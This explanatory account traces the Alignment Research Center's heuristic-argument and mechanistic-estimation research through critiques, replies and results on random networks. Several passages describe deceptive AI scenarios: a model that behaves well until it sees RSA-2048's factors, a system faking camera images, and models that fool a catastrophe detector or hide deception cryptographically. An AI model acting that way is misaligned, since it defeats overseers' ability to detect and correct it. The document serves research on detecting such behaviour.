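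Even if true, the conjecture would also not establish the claim ARC needs. It concerns reversible circuits rather than neural networks, and one commenter suggested that ARC should show that it implies something about trained transformers. As a possible step toward trained networks, researchers could state a similar conjecture about wide random networks, whose outputs are nearly independent if their activation function averages zero over normally distributed inputs, as tanh does. The conjecture guarantees only that short advice exists, and finding that advice could still take too long, which Christiano had considered the most serious risk in 2022.

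### Vaintrob's change of mind

Dmitry Vaintrob spent about three months at ARC in spring 2024 and left thinking that its basic idea was a mistake. In *Steelmanning heuristic arguments*, published on 13 April 2025, he explained why he had changed his mind. He had originally accepted that assuming independence is useful in both statistics and number theory, but had seen no reason why this should lead to a single formal language covering both. He compared ARC's hope to expecting a theory that unites chemistry and information because DNA is of interest in both.

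A conversation with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson about the no-coincidence principle changed his mind. Suppose a circuit with five output bits never outputs five zeros. This might happen by chance. If the last output bit depends on only three input bits, it is computed by one of 256 possible functions, and one of those always gives 1. So the circuit has at least a 1 in 256 chance of having the property, whereas a random function of a long input has almost no chance.

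But a circuit might instead always output 0 because part of it searches for counterexamples to the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved claim about the distribution of primes, and none exist. A complete list of reasons for circuits' behavior would have to include both statistical and logical ones. Vaintrob now thought that describing such reasons was a real problem that neither logic nor statistics already covered.

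Vaintrob expected ambitious versions of the principle to fail. Some true statements have no proof, so some reasons will always be out of reach. Cryptography also makes it possible to build programs whose surprising behavior has a reason that nobody can find without a secret key. This is a weaker objection to ARC's conjecture than to its plan, because the advice in the conjecture could include the key, while someone trying to explain a trained network doesn't start with it. He therefore thought heuristic arguments would be of little use against a model that hid its deception cryptographically. He also thought ARC had no results yet that were exciting enough to justify the approach, and advised it to spend less time on general questions of logic and more on particular systems.

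### Matolcsi's three posts

David Matolcsi worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and left because he had become very skeptical of its plan. He published his objections between 30 April and 2 May 2025. ARC had supported the project, and in its *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda* it recommended the posts to readers who wanted to understand the plan and the objections to it. Matolcsi warned that he had never fully understood Christiano's and Xu's views, so he might have misrepresented ARC's answers. As he remembered it, people at ARC usually gave the ambitious plan a 10 to 20% chance of success. He gave it roughly zero, though he thought some useful technique might come out of the work.

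Matolcsi was unsure about the no-coincidence principle itself. ARC's researchers had tested it on well-known theorems and conjectures and nearly always found a simple heuristic reason for them to be true. They found none for the Hadamard conjecture, which states that for every size divisible by four, there is a square table of +1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their positions. Mathematicians overwhelmingly believe it. ARC therefore had to believe that the conjecture was false or had a simple explanation that everyone had missed, and he thought it awkward for an alignment plan to depend on this.

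#### Which facts need explaining

Matolcsi worried most about facts that a model learns from its data. GPT-2 follows "Barack" with "Obama" because people do, and nothing inside the network explains why a man of that name became president. An explanation of the network has to assume this fact. But if an explanation can assume anything, it could also assume that "the model behaves well when asked to", and a deceptive model would pass. ARC needed a way to distinguish the two kinds of assumption. According to Matolcsi, it had made little progress on this problem and often postponed its hardest questions until the problem could be solved.

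ARC hoped to avoid drawing a line by scoring explanations on how much they accounted for and letting a search with a limited computing budget find the most valuable parts first. Matolcsi thought the budget could easily go to the wrong things. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and the Moon orbits the Earth, but has no theory connecting them. A search for better explanations might spend its budget rediscovering Newton's law of gravity, which the model never used, before it reached anything related to deception.

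A commenter replied that ordinary training has the same problem and solves it. A network has too few parameters to memorize everything, and gradient descent learns to store names and compress facts about falling objects without explicit instructions, because this lowers the loss. A search for explanations with a similar enough objective should make the same choices, and it would try to explain deception because training hadn't stored it as a basic fact.

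Matolcsi was not convinced. He argued that training finds useful regularities because they improve predictions. A scheming model performs just as well in training as an honest one, so explaining the scheming neither helps account for performance nor makes the explanation simpler. He could not see what objective would lead the search to explain the scheming anyway while ignoring countless other details that also make no difference to performance.

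Matolcsi had a related worry about explaining behavior by goals. People expect food in a shop because the staff are competent and their job is to stock the shelves, and a short explanation of almost anything involving people or AI systems will contain steps like this. But "the system wants the camera to show a diamond, and it is competent" is true of both a system that guards the diamond and one that fakes the picture. He never learned how much of an explanation could consist of such goal-based steps.

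#### Detecting anomalies

The second post dealt with mechanistic anomaly detection, ARC's 2022 proposal to flag familiar outputs that have unfamiliar causes. Some of Matolcsi's objections applied even to safe distillation, an easier version of the problem with a slow trusted model and a fast untrusted one. ARC hoped to match parts of one model to parts of the other. Matolcsi gave the example of a fast chess network and a program that searches every possible continuation of the game. The two often choose the same move, but he could not imagine which parts of the network would correspond to which parts of the search.

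In the general version, useful but unfamiliar plans were the main difficulty, as Christiano had recognized from the start. Matolcsi described a robber who sends a swarm of tiny robots to steal the diamond, and an AI system that builds its own swarm to shoot them down. He doubted that any rule would class this as normal and still flag tampering. By then ARC had an idea for distinguishing honest protection from tampering. Removing half the actions of a system that is honestly guarding the diamond may make the diamond disappear, but all the cameras will agree that it is gone. Removing half the actions of a system that is faking the pictures may make the cameras disagree.

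Matolcsi thought the idea was clever but found cases where it fails. Suppose the robber is tampering with the cameras and the AI system is defending them. Removing half the defense leaves half the cameras faked, so the test would flag the honest system, and ARC had no answer to this. The test could also miss a system that hires people to do the tampering, since half of the hiring process might produce nothing. He saw little connection between the test and heuristic explanations, and thought the test had been added after the original proposal ran into problems.

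#### Estimating rare failures

The third post began with a model that misbehaves only when a prompt is at once extremely untrue, unnecessary and unkind. If each quality appears in 2 of 10,000 test prompts and the three are independent, the chance that all three appear together is 8 in a trillion. But unkind prompts may well tend to be untrue, because of how people write them, and the model's weights need not contain any information about that tendency. ARC held that an estimate only had to account for what the model itself had learned. Matolcsi thought this was reasonable, but that it ruled out useful predictions of ordinary misbehavior, since a model probably has not learned how often people will provoke it.

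Matolcsi also doubted ARC's plan to train models to lower their estimated chance of causing a catastrophe. He used an old counterexample of Christiano's, a deceptive model that behaves well until it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody has factored. One day someone will factor it, and the model will recognize the factors by multiplying them. Until then, any distribution that people can write down gives the right factors an astronomically small probability. Even a perfect estimate of the danger would therefore be so small that training against it would probably change nothing.

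Matolcsi also doubted that such an estimator was possible. In ARC's experiments on rare outputs, its method did worse than importance sampling, and those experiments covered only single tokens. Matolcsi asked how anyone would estimate the probability that ChatGPT, given ten random English words, writes at least 100 words ending in "I want to kill you". He could not see how to add up the many unlikely routes to that ending. ARC usually replied that an estimator needs to know only as much as the model does. Matolcsi pointed out that if this means knowing the probability a scheming model assigns to its own signal, then extracting that probability is the ELK problem again.

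### Replies in 2025 and 2026

Hilton thought the posts described the plan well. He thought the best argument for the research was that a formal framework for heuristic arguments that worked on neural networks would probably be useful for something, even if anomaly detection and rare-failure estimates had to change. The objections that worried him most were false alarms in anomaly detection, tiny probabilities lost in the noise, and facts learned from data. He had hoped to leave the last until later. Matolcsi answered that ARC would certainly have to solve it before its methods could work on arbitrary networks, and probably even before they could work on a varied set of networks doing simple algorithmic tasks. After talking to colleagues, Hilton conceded that no realistic use for alignment could avoid the problem, since any model that posed a real alignment problem would have learned from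 real data. He still expected it to be easier once ARC had a working notion of explanation, but agreed that ARC should do some work on both at once.

A fuller answer, almost certainly by Christiano, appeared under the first post in 2026. Its author wrote that he was back at ARC, and *Returning to ARC* announces Christiano's return to lead it. He thought ARC's answers to most of the questions were now much clearer, as well as bolder and easier to prove wrong.

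The main change was that ARC no longer treated any fact about a computation as too basic to explain. In 2024 it was willing to accept that a queen's value in chess might have no simpler explanation than the results of many games. It now held that an estimator should be able to use a chess-playing network's weights to predict how much losing a queen lowers the network's chance of beating a given opponent, and to do so more accurately than by playing the games. The estimator would need data only for facts about the outside world, such as which name follows "Barack".

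This gives a principled answer to Matolcsi's question about where to draw the line. A method that prefers simple facts would also reject an attempt to treat good behavior as a fact about the data, by claiming that the data happen to include only inputs on which the model behaves well, because a description of such data would have to contain the model. Christiano admitted that deciding which facts about the world to learn still involved choosing what to spend effort on. He proposed learning whatever was needed to predict the model's loss, arguing that the model could have learned nothing more from its data.

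The answer to the scheming objection was more drastic. In 2025 ARC had imagined an explanation π built to account for chosen behaviors within a budget. Christiano now described a series of estimators G_m(X | π), where m is the amount of computation. A single π, with about as many parameters as the network, would describe all the structure that training had put into the network, and raising m would fill in the unimportant details. Because π would no longer be limited to chosen behaviors, it would cover scheming whether or not scheming affected the loss. Answering a question that took n bits to state might require another n bits of advice.

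If ARC could build such an explanation, the objection would disappear. But ARC would then have to explain everything instead of choosing what to explain, and Christiano accepted that the plan now looked a lot more ambitious and that the difficulty had moved to its earlier steps. The evidence is weakest for those steps. An ARC researcher, giving his own views in ARC's 2026 overview, acknowledged that ARC didn't fully understand any non-trivial case of turning a network's structure into advice. He thought that continued failure on simple examples would be a huge red flag.

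Christiano partly agreed with Matolcsi about goals. He wrote that if an AI system builds another one to do its job, nothing guarantees that the second will be aligned, and that ARC could only offer the first system the same techniques it offers people.

Matolcsi's objections in his second and third posts mostly stand. The same 2026 overview put anomaly detection largely on hold, and its author could not begin to explain how it would work. Nobody had turned it into a well-defined conjecture, so there was no algorithm to test on the cases of the robot swarm and the defended cameras. ARC had acknowledged the RSA-2048 problem while Matolcsi was there and believed that solving it would need a more sophisticated kind of estimate, but he knew of no proposal for one, and Christiano's comment didn't offer any. Matolcsi thanked Christiano for the update and said he was no longer close enough to the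 work to judge it.

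## The matching sampling principle, 2025

Most of Matolcsi's objections concerned how ARC hoped to use an estimator, but during 2025 ARC worked mainly on the estimator itself. *Competing with sampling*, which Eric Neyman wrote towards the end of the year, describes this work. ARC had long wanted mechanistic estimates, which come from the structure of a computation, but had no way to judge when one was good enough. In the 2022 paper, covariance propagation estimated an average as 7 when the true value was 15, and none of the properties ARC listed there set a limit on acceptable error.

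In 2025, ARC chose random sampling as its benchmark for mechanistic estimates. A mechanistic estimate would be good enough if it was at least as accurate as one made by running the network on random inputs, using the same amount of computation. Researchers can check this by experiment or proof for any particular kind of network. Neyman thought most of ARC's progress that year came from pursuing this goal.

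### Training against a catastrophe detector

The intended safety use starts with a model M and a catastrophe detector C, the kind of program Xu had described in 2024, which returns 1 for a catastrophic output and 0 for any other. C might be a group of systems as capable as GPT-5 that investigate each output carefully. Developers then run two training processes at once. One adjusts a distribution D of inputs to make catastrophes more common, and the other adjusts M to make them rarer. Both need to know the catastrophe rate,

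E[C(M(x))], where x comes from D.

C may take much longer to run than M, so developers can't simply check every output after release.

ARC saw two main problems with this scheme. One is that a model smarter than C might fool it. ARC hoped to solve this with mechanistic anomaly detection, which would flag outputs that C passes for an unusual reason so that M could be trained to avoid those too. This depends on a method that nobody has worked out. The other problem is computing the rate. As training makes catastrophes rarer, random sampling takes longer to find one, and *Competing with sampling* is about how to avoid this slowdown.

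In ARC's example, C returns 1 only if three conditions are all true of the output. Each is true for one input in a million, and the structure of M, C and D shows that the three are independent. The catastrophe rate is therefore

10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸.

Direct sampling would need about 10¹⁸ inputs to see one catastrophe. Measuring the three conditions separately takes about a million inputs each, or 3 × 10⁶ in total. These figures are rough, since a million inputs would show each condition only about once. Either method would need a hundred times as many inputs to measure rates to within about 10%.

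The saving depends on the conditions being independent. If the third condition were always true when the first two were, the real rate would be 10⁻¹², a million times higher than the estimate. Nobody could discover this from 3 million random inputs, because the first two conditions would almost certainly never occur together. The evidence for independence has to come from inside the network. ARC said it could probably do better if it also understood the structure of each condition, since the example still uses sampling to estimate how often each one holds.

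*My Trip to the Alignment Research Center*, a visitor's account from December 2025, gives a similar example and compares it to bridge engineering, where builders need physical reasons to expect a bridge to stand in extreme heat and heavy traffic, as well as a record of bridges that haven't fallen.

### Stating the principle

The matching sampling principle (MSP) is ARC's conjecture that mechanistic estimates can always do at least as well as sampling. It treats the model and the detector as a single network M, whose average output is the catastrophe rate. The estimator, G, receives four things:

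- The network's weights, θ.
- Advice, π, which describes the network's structure. It can be at most a constant times as long as θ.
- A context, c, which is a second input to the network that stays fixed while the ordinary input x varies.
- A tolerance, ε, which sets how accurate the estimate must be and how long G may take.

The conjecture is that for every architecture there is an estimator G such that, for every setting of the weights, there is some advice π for which the following three conditions hold for every ε above 0.

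1. **Running time.** G takes at most a constant times as long as 1/ε² runs of the network.
2. **Error.** On average over random contexts, the squared error is at most ε² times the variance of the network's output:

E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² × E_c[Var_x(M(c, x))]

3. **Method.** G is mechanistic.

The limits on time and error match what sampling achieves. Averaging the outputs of 1/ε² random inputs gives an expected squared error of exactly ε² times the variance. With ε = 0.01, for example, G may take about as long as 10,000 runs. If the network outputs 0 and 1 equally often, the variance is 0.25, so the typical error may be at most 0.005. The time limit ignores constant factors, so an estimator that takes a thousand times as long as sampling at every tolerance would still satisfy it. A proof of the principle for some kind of network therefore doesn't show that the estimator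 is faster than sampling in practice.

ARC still didn't need people to understand the explanation. It thought the advice might be as large as the network and just as hard to read, which wouldn't matter as long as an algorithm could use it.

#### Why there is a context

ARC's first version of the principle had no context, and it had a loophole. The advice could be the network's average output, which G could copy. This would satisfy the limits on time and error without describing any structure.

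Adding a context c prevents the advice from simply containing the answer. The advice must be the same for every context, and the estimate must be accurate on average when c is chosen at random. If c is 100 bits long, there are about 10³⁰ contexts, far too many for the advice to list an answer for each. The reasoning is that an estimator that captures how a network works should be able to answer many questions about it, as long as nobody picks the questions to be especially hard.

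That exception is why the error condition averages over contexts instead of applying to each one. A network could treat c as a computer program and run it on x. If G had to be accurate for every c, it would have to analyze every possible program with no advice about any of them, which ARC thought was too strong a requirement.

#### Where the inputs come from

The principle assumes that x is a string of random bits, unlike the inputs people give a language model. ARC suggested including a generator in M that turns random bits into realistic inputs, such as pictures of animals. The estimator would then analyze the generator and the model together.

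This only partly restores the distribution D from the safety scheme. *Where did D go?* argues that there is a gap between ARC's motivation, in which D acts as an attacker looking for narrow triggers, and its formal work. A generator can produce only inputs that some feasible program can sample, but ARC also wanted D to include inputs that nobody can sample, such as the prime factors of RSA-2048 in Christiano's counterexample. A generator inside M would have to factor the number to produce them.

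#### Building the explanation during training

ARC also stated a "train and explain" version, which requires a way to find good advice as well as its existence. A training algorithm T takes a string of random bits s, which sets the starting weights and the choice of training data, and produces the weights θ. An explaining algorithm E takes the same random bits and produces the advice π. The conjecture is that for every T there is an E that takes at most a constant times as long as T and whose advice lets G meet the same conditions, averaged over s as well as c.

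E would monitor training and add to the explanation as T adds structure to the network. If E took exactly as long as T, making a safe model would take twice as much computation as making an ordinary one, an increase ARC considered small compared with the benefit of avoiding catastrophe. The original version is a special case in which both algorithms have unlimited time, so T can pick the worst possible weights and E the most helpful advice.

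G doesn't need to check that the advice is true. Suppose T tries many random settings of the weights and keeps the one whose average output is highest purely by luck. E can observe this and report that the network's average output is unusually high, but it has no short way to prove it. A version with checkable advice would need to multiply G's time by the number of weights, which is 175 billion for GPT-3. ARC didn't expect this to be feasible.

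ARC also noticed that the tolerance is almost unnecessary. A larger network can run M on m random inputs and output the average. Its output's variance is 1/m of the original, so an estimator that matches one run of the larger network also matches m runs of M. The only requirement is that the same estimator work for every m.

### What "mechanistic" excludes

Ordinary sampling nearly satisfies the limits on time and error by definition, so the interesting part of the principle is that G must be mechanistic. ARC had no formal definition of "mechanistic", but loosely it meant that G deduces the average from the network's structure and so finds the reason for it, whereas sampling shows only that there must be a reason.

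ARC explained the difference with a network that takes n bits as input. The advice comes from a simple argument, such as mean propagation, and suggests an average output of 0 without describing any other structure. G then runs the network on 100 inputs, and it outputs 1 every time. Sampling would estimate the average as 1, but a mechanistic estimator has to answer

100/2ⁿ.

Knowing that 100 of the 2ⁿ outputs are 1 adds 100/2ⁿ to G's estimate of the average. G has no evidence that the other outputs are also 1, so its estimate for those stays at 0. With 100 input bits, its answer would be about 8 × 10⁻²⁹. If the network does output 1 every time, ARC believes some short explanation accounts for this, and G may answer 1 only if the advice includes that explanation.

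In 2025, ARC distinguished mechanistic estimates from estimates that generalize from examples. It had drawn the same distinction in 2022 between deductive and inductive reasoning, when it used the word "heuristic" for what it now called mechanistic. ARC deliberately avoided generalizing from examples because such an estimate can be wrong about a model that behaves well on every example, as a deceptively aligned model does.

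In 2025 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered the rule of thumb that a method is mechanistic if it avoids random or pseudorandom sampling, but admitted that this wasn't quite right. ARC's 2026 overview instead gives a rule against ever assuming that unexamined behavior resembles examined behavior. This applies to every part of a network as well as to its outputs. For example, if two neurons are correlated on 100 sampled inputs, the rule forbids assuming that they are correlated in general.

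Under this rule, an estimator may use randomness to choose what to examine. The overview gives the example of estimating how many more numbers up to 2³⁰ have an even number of prime factors than an odd number, as a fraction of all of them. If 1,000 randomly chosen numbers include 520 with an even number of prime factors and 480 with an odd number, sampling gives 40/1,000, or 4%. A mechanistic estimator that treats the numbers as unrelated gives 40/2³⁰, or about 0.000004%, because the 1,000 results don't affect its estimates for the rest. If the numbers were related, this could be badly wrong, and someone would have to supply the relationship as advice.

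ARC said its researchers had strong enough opinions about what counts as "mechanistic" for the principle to guide their work. That is reasonable for algorithms that clearly never generalize from samples, such as those ARC developed in 2025. But nobody could prove or refute the general principle without first defining "mechanistic".

### Why ARC expects structure to be enough

ARC argues that a method that can't generalize from samples could still match sampling, even though sampling works on any network. The argument starts with a circuit that takes 100 input bits and outputs 0 or 1. Mean propagation estimates that the circuit outputs 1 half the time, but the true rate is 49%, a difference too large to be luck. Sampling about 10,000 random inputs is enough to detect it. By the no-coincidence principle, something in the circuit must explain the difference, and the advice can describe it.

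Several gates might share inputs, which would make their outputs correlated. Given advice that describes this, G could correct its estimate without running the circuit. Alternatively, only the first 10 bits might affect the output, and the circuit might output 1 for 49% of their 1,024 settings. Given advice that the other 90 bits don't matter, G would run the circuit on all 1,024 settings and get the exact answer.

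If G had time for only 512 runs, it would check 512 settings and count each of the others as one half. Its expected squared error would be about a quarter of sampling's. Sampling comes closest to G at 512 runs, and G's advantage is larger with either more runs or fewer. ARC used the example to explain why it aimed only to match sampling in general. When the remaining uncertainty is truly random and G has time to resolve a large part of it, knowing the structure gives only a modest advantage.

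ARC expected that a mechanistic estimator that matched sampling for every possible setting of the weights would do far better than sampling when the weights had a lot of structure, as in trained networks. This expectation connects the principle to safety, but it doesn't follow from the three conditions.

The most general case is a network that treats its weights as a computer program and runs it for up to a million steps. An estimator that worked for this case would work for every architecture, since a program can describe any network. ARC proposed giving the estimator a compressed version of the program as advice. If structure always makes a program shorter to describe, a fully compressed program has no structure left for the estimator to miss, and a method that works on typical random programs might work on it. ARC didn't know whether an explaining algorithm could find the compressed version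 as quickly as training finds the weights.

### Random half-spaces: proved and tested

ARC first tried the principle on a problem with no training and no advice. Given k random directions in n-dimensional space, the task is to estimate how often a random vector x points less than 90 degrees away from all of them. The vectors within 90 degrees of any one direction fill half the space, so the answer is the fraction of the space where all k halves overlap. This is a geometric description of the one-layer problem from Hilton's October 2025 talk. In the principle's terms, the directions are the context and θ is empty.

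The algorithm adds one half-space at a time. It keeps a polynomial that approximates the function equal to 1 inside the region formed so far and 0 outside it. At each step it multiplies the polynomial by the next half-space's function and replaces the result with its best polynomial approximation of a fixed degree. The average of the final polynomial is the estimate.

The case of two half-spaces shows what the polynomial adds. Suppose their directions are 60 degrees apart. The true answer is one third. A polynomial of degree 0 is a constant, which treats the half-spaces as independent and gives 1/2 × 1/2 = 0.25. A polynomial of degree 1 also records which way the first half-space points. With inputs from a normal distribution, which gives the same true answer, the estimate becomes

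1/4 + cos(60°)/(2π) ≈ 0.330.

Higher degrees would bring it closer to 0.333.

To match sampling, the degree d has to be the largest whole number for which nᵈ is at most 1/ε². With n = 1,000 dimensions and a budget of 1/ε² = 1,000,000 runs, d is 2. The algorithm can use about n/ε² steps on each half-space, or a billion in this example, and still keep up with sampling. Finding the best polynomial by ordinary regression would take around 1/ε⁴ steps, or a trillion. ARC avoided this by writing the polynomials in terms of Hermite polynomials, such as z and z² − 1, which are uncorrelated with each other when z is normally distributed. The running time then grows roughly as 1/ε², with a logarithmic factor that matters only when ε is extremely small.

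ARC reported that the algorithm competed with sampling in theory and in practice. It had also extended the method to estimate the chance that a random assignment satisfies a random logical formula, and the permanent of a matrix with random ±1 entries. ARC had not yet published this work, though it later described the general method in a post about averages of random products.

Two variations remained open. In one, the directions come from a distribution that favors some parts of the space. ARC thought that, apart from some details, it had solved the case where the distribution is stretched only along its average direction, but it had no general solution. In the other, a learning algorithm chooses the directions, and ARC didn't yet know whether an estimator would need advice.

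### Random networks: tested, with a sketched proof

The next problem was to estimate the average output of a multilayer perceptron (MLP) with random weights when its inputs come from a normal distribution. The MLP has n inputs, a fixed number of hidden layers with n neurons each, and a single output. Again there is no advice, because random weights have no structure to describe.

ARC's solution was cumulant propagation, the method from the 2022 paper that tracks how groups of numbers vary together. At the input, each number has variance 1 and every other cumulant is 0. The algorithm uses these to estimate the cumulants of the first layer, then uses those to estimate the second layer's, and so on to the last layer, where the estimated mean is the answer.

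The 2022 method worked only for sums and products, but an MLP also applies a nonlinear function to each number. ARC replaced this function with a polynomial, which uses only sums and products. For the function that replaces negative numbers with zero, and an input z with mean 0 and variance 1, the best polynomial of degree 2 is approximately

0.399 + 0.5z + 0.199(z² − 1).

This gives almost exactly 2 at z = 2 and almost exactly 0 at z = −2, as it should, but it gives 0.2 instead of 0 at z = 0. The algorithm chooses a new polynomial for each number, using its estimates of that number's mean and variance, so the approximation is most accurate where values are most common.

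The budget determines how many cumulants the algorithm tracks, just as it determines the degree of the polynomial in the half-space problem. If each layer has 1,000 numbers and the budget is 10 million runs, the algorithm tracks groups of up to two numbers, since there are about a million pairs but a billion triples. It also tracks some larger groups in which the same number appears more than once, because these matter more than groups of different numbers.

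ARC had experiments showing that the algorithm was competitive with sampling and was still checking a sketch of a proof. The proof applied to networks with a fixed number of layers, in the limit of large width, and required a tolerance that shrinks no faster than a fixed power of the width. It didn't cover narrow networks or other designs, such as transformers. ARC expected recurrent networks, which reuse the same weights, to be much harder because they can carry out any computation, which makes interesting structure far more likely to appear in them by chance. Estimating their average output might be a major step towards the full principle.

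### A trained second layer: partial

The last problem was ARC's first serious attempt at a trained network, an MLP with one very wide hidden layer. The first layer of weights is random, and the second is trained by gradient descent. ARC divided the task into two parts. The first was to find an estimator that matches sampling for any second layer, given suitable advice. The second was to produce that advice from a record of the training run, in time proportional to the record's length.

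Cumulant propagation probably wouldn't work here. In a random network, the cumulants of large groups are usually small enough to ignore, but someone could choose the second layer so that these cumulants matter most. ARC therefore looked at f(x), the number the network computes just before its final nonlinear step, because the cumulants of f(x) would be enough to estimate the average output.

The function f is close to a polynomial, and its cumulants follow from the polynomial's coefficients. For a single input z and the polynomial az + b(z² − 1), they are:

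- mean: 0
- variance: a² + 2b²
- third cumulant: 6a²b + 8b³

Each term multiplies several coefficients together. With many inputs, a becomes a list of numbers, b a table, and higher coefficients tables with more dimensions, called tensors. Each term then joins copies of these tensors in a particular way and adds up the products. A full description of f has infinitely many terms.

This left ARC with two tasks. The first was to find the tensors, and ARC's solution was to put them in the advice. The advice can be about as long as the list of second-layer weights, which has one weight per hidden neuron. If the hidden layer has more neurons than the budget has runs, all the tensors that matter will fit. ARC also believed it could learn the tensors during training.

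ARC had not finished the second task, adding up the terms. If the hidden layer is enormous compared with the input, there is time to approximate the sum by brute force. For a layer that is large but not enormous, ARC needed a faster way to calculate the terms and to recognize negligible ones early. It had made substantial progress on this.

ARC was unsure whether the finished algorithm would be faster than sampling in practice. It would probably be complicated, which could make it slower, but it might do much better on typical networks than in the worst case. ARC also acknowledged that the setting was narrow, since real networks usually have many layers and training changes all of them.

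### When zero is a good enough answer

One objection from outside ARC is that the error condition is too easy to meet for rare events, which are the ones that matter for safety. If catastrophes are rare enough, an estimator that ignores the network and answers 0 will already have a very small squared error. Suppose a network outputs 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, whatever the context. The variance is p(1 − p), so the principle allows a squared error of ε²p(1 − p). Answering 0 has a squared error of p², so it passes whenever

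p/(1 − p) ≤ ε².

For small p, this means 0 is an acceptable estimate unless the budget is more than about 1/p runs. In the example with three conditions, p is 10⁻¹⁸. With 3 million runs, the expected squared error of sampling is about 3 × 10⁻²⁵, while the squared error of answering 0 is 10⁻³⁶. By this measure, answering 0 is hundreds of billions of times better than sampling, but it gives developers no information about the risk and no way to train the model to lower it.

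Matching sampling is a low standard for very rare events, because sampling on a small budget nearly always returns 0. The estimator couldn't answer 0 for every network, since some output 1 often, but the advice could identify the networks that rarely do. Answering 0 for those would be acceptable until the budget was large enough for sampling to find catastrophes. Using a different measure of error wouldn't solve this, because sampling would still give nearly always the same answer on a small budget.

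The average over contexts rules out some of these cases. Suppose one context in a million always leads to catastrophe and the others never do. The output doesn't vary within any context, so the variance is 0 and the principle allows no error. An estimator that always answers 0 has an average squared error of one in a million, so it fails on every budget. The objection therefore applies when catastrophes depend on x, but much less when they depend mainly on c.

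Answering 0 can compete with sampling when the event is rare, but this has little bearing on the work on MLPs, where the average output is usually not the probability of a rare event. It matters more for the half-spaces. With 20 random half-spaces in a space of many dimensions, the overlap is about one millionth of the space, so answering 0 would compete with sampling on any budget below about a million runs. ARC's algorithm does better than answering 0 even with a polynomial of degree 0, which gives 2⁻²⁰, the right order of magnitude. For a trained model with a one-in-a-quintillion failure, ARC was relying on its further hope that an estimator able to match sampling on every network would far outperform sampling on structured ones.

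## Results and the restated plan, 2026

In May 2026 ARC published the finished version of its work on random networks, *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. Wilson Wu, Victor Lecomte, Mike Winer, George Robinson, Hilton and Christiano proved that an algorithm can estimate a wide random network's average output with less computation than sampling, and tested it on networks of realistic width. Wilson Wu is a different researcher from Gabriel Wu, who had studied rare outputs.

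### Wide random networks

The network is an MLP with L hidden layers and n numbers in every layer, including the input and the output. Its weights come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 2/n, and its inputs from one with mean 0 and variance 1. The algorithm receives the weights of one network and estimates that network's average output over all inputs. The researchers average the squared error over many random networks.

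One run of the network takes about n² steps, so sampling takes about n²/ε² steps to reach a mean squared error of ε². Wu and colleagues proved that the basic form of their algorithm, a refined cumulant propagation, takes the same number of steps up to constant factors. A version that stores its data more compactly takes about n/ε² steps once ε² falls to about 1/n², which makes it n times faster than sampling.

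As in ARC's 2025 sketch, the number of layers stays fixed while the width grows, so the proofs don't guarantee anything at a particular width. They also require the activation function to be a polynomial, though Wu and colleagues believed they could extend them to other functions with more effort. Their experiments mostly used ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and is not a polynomial.

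The algorithm tracks the cumulants of groups of up to K numbers, and its error shrinks in proportion to 1/nᴷ, where n is the network's width. With K = 2 and a width of 256, it takes about as much computation as 256 runs of the network. Ignoring constant factors and depth, its error is about what 65,536 runs would give.

Reaching this accuracy required a change to the 2022 method. In a random network of large width n, two different neurons usually have a covariance of about 1/√n, which is 1/16 at width 256. The terms the algorithm drops when it replaces the activation function with a polynomial contain higher powers of that covariance, so they are small (the cube of 1/16 is 1/4,096). But a neuron's covariance with itself is its variance, which doesn't shrink as the network widens, so dropping the same terms there leaves an error of constant size. Wu and colleagues therefore separately calculated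 the quantities in which a neuron appears more than once. When they removed this correction and a related one, the error no longer fell with width. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* says that ARC found these details only because it had made beating random sampling its goal.

The algorithm does less well on deeper networks. Wu and colleagues conjectured that its error is at most a constant times (L/n)ᴷ. Raising K by one multiplies the computation by about n. With that much extra computation, sampling would make its error n times smaller, but if the conjecture is right, the algorithm's error becomes only n/L times smaller. Each increase in K would therefore reduce the algorithm's lead over sampling by a factor of about L.

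The measurements are consistent with this. At width 256, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and by 10 to 100 with four. With eight layers, they fell behind sampling when K reached 4. Wu and colleagues compared their estimates with averages over 2³⁴ runs, about 17 billion, for five random seeds. Quasi-random sampling, which spreads inputs more evenly than chance does, improved on ordinary sampling by a factor of only 1 to 10.

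These comparisons count arithmetic operations, not running time. ARC's algorithms often run slower than sampling because nobody has seriously tried to optimize the code.

The paper also gives a partial answer to the objection that, for rare events, an estimator could satisfy the matching sampling principle by answering 0. Wu and colleagues replaced the last activation function with one that outputs 1 if its input is above 3 and 0 otherwise, so the network's average output was a small probability. Their algorithm used about as much computation as 5,695 runs of the network. For probabilities of about one in 570,000, a hundred times smaller than 1/5,695, its typical error was under 30% of the true value, whereas answering 0 would give an error of 100%. It outperformed every alternative they tried until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times smaller than 1/5,695. However, the event was only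 a single number passing a threshold in a random network, and a dangerous behavior in a trained model would depend on structure that random networks lack.

Because the estimates change smoothly with the weights, gradient descent can lower them without running the network on any input. Wu and colleagues used this to train a network of width 8 to imitate a random one of width 16. The method worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, perhaps because the estimator has good guarantees only for random weights and the smaller network's weights stop being random once training starts. They also credited an earlier group with training small models in 2022 by propagating covariances.

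### Averages of random products

On 15 May, Hilton, Robinson and colleagues published *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products*, which they called an interim technical update. It describes general methods that are competitive with sampling on several other problems. Each problem involves finding the average of a product of many factors, though the problems look unrelated.

For random half-spaces, each factor is 1 if a vector lies in a given half-space and 0 if it doesn't, so the product is 1 only if the vector lies in all of them. For a random logical formula, each factor is 1 if a random assignment satisfies a given clause and 0 if it doesn't, so the average is the fraction of assignments that satisfy the whole formula. The permanent of an n × n table can be written in the same form. It is the average product of n entries, chosen at random with one from each row and one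 from each column, times the number of ways to choose them. For a 2 × 2 table with rows (a, b) and (c, d), there are two ways, so the permanent is 2 × (ad + bc)/2 = ad + bc.

ARC's approach therefore doesn't rely on anything peculiar to neural networks. But the directions, clauses and table entries are all random, so these problems, like random networks, have no trained structure.

### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

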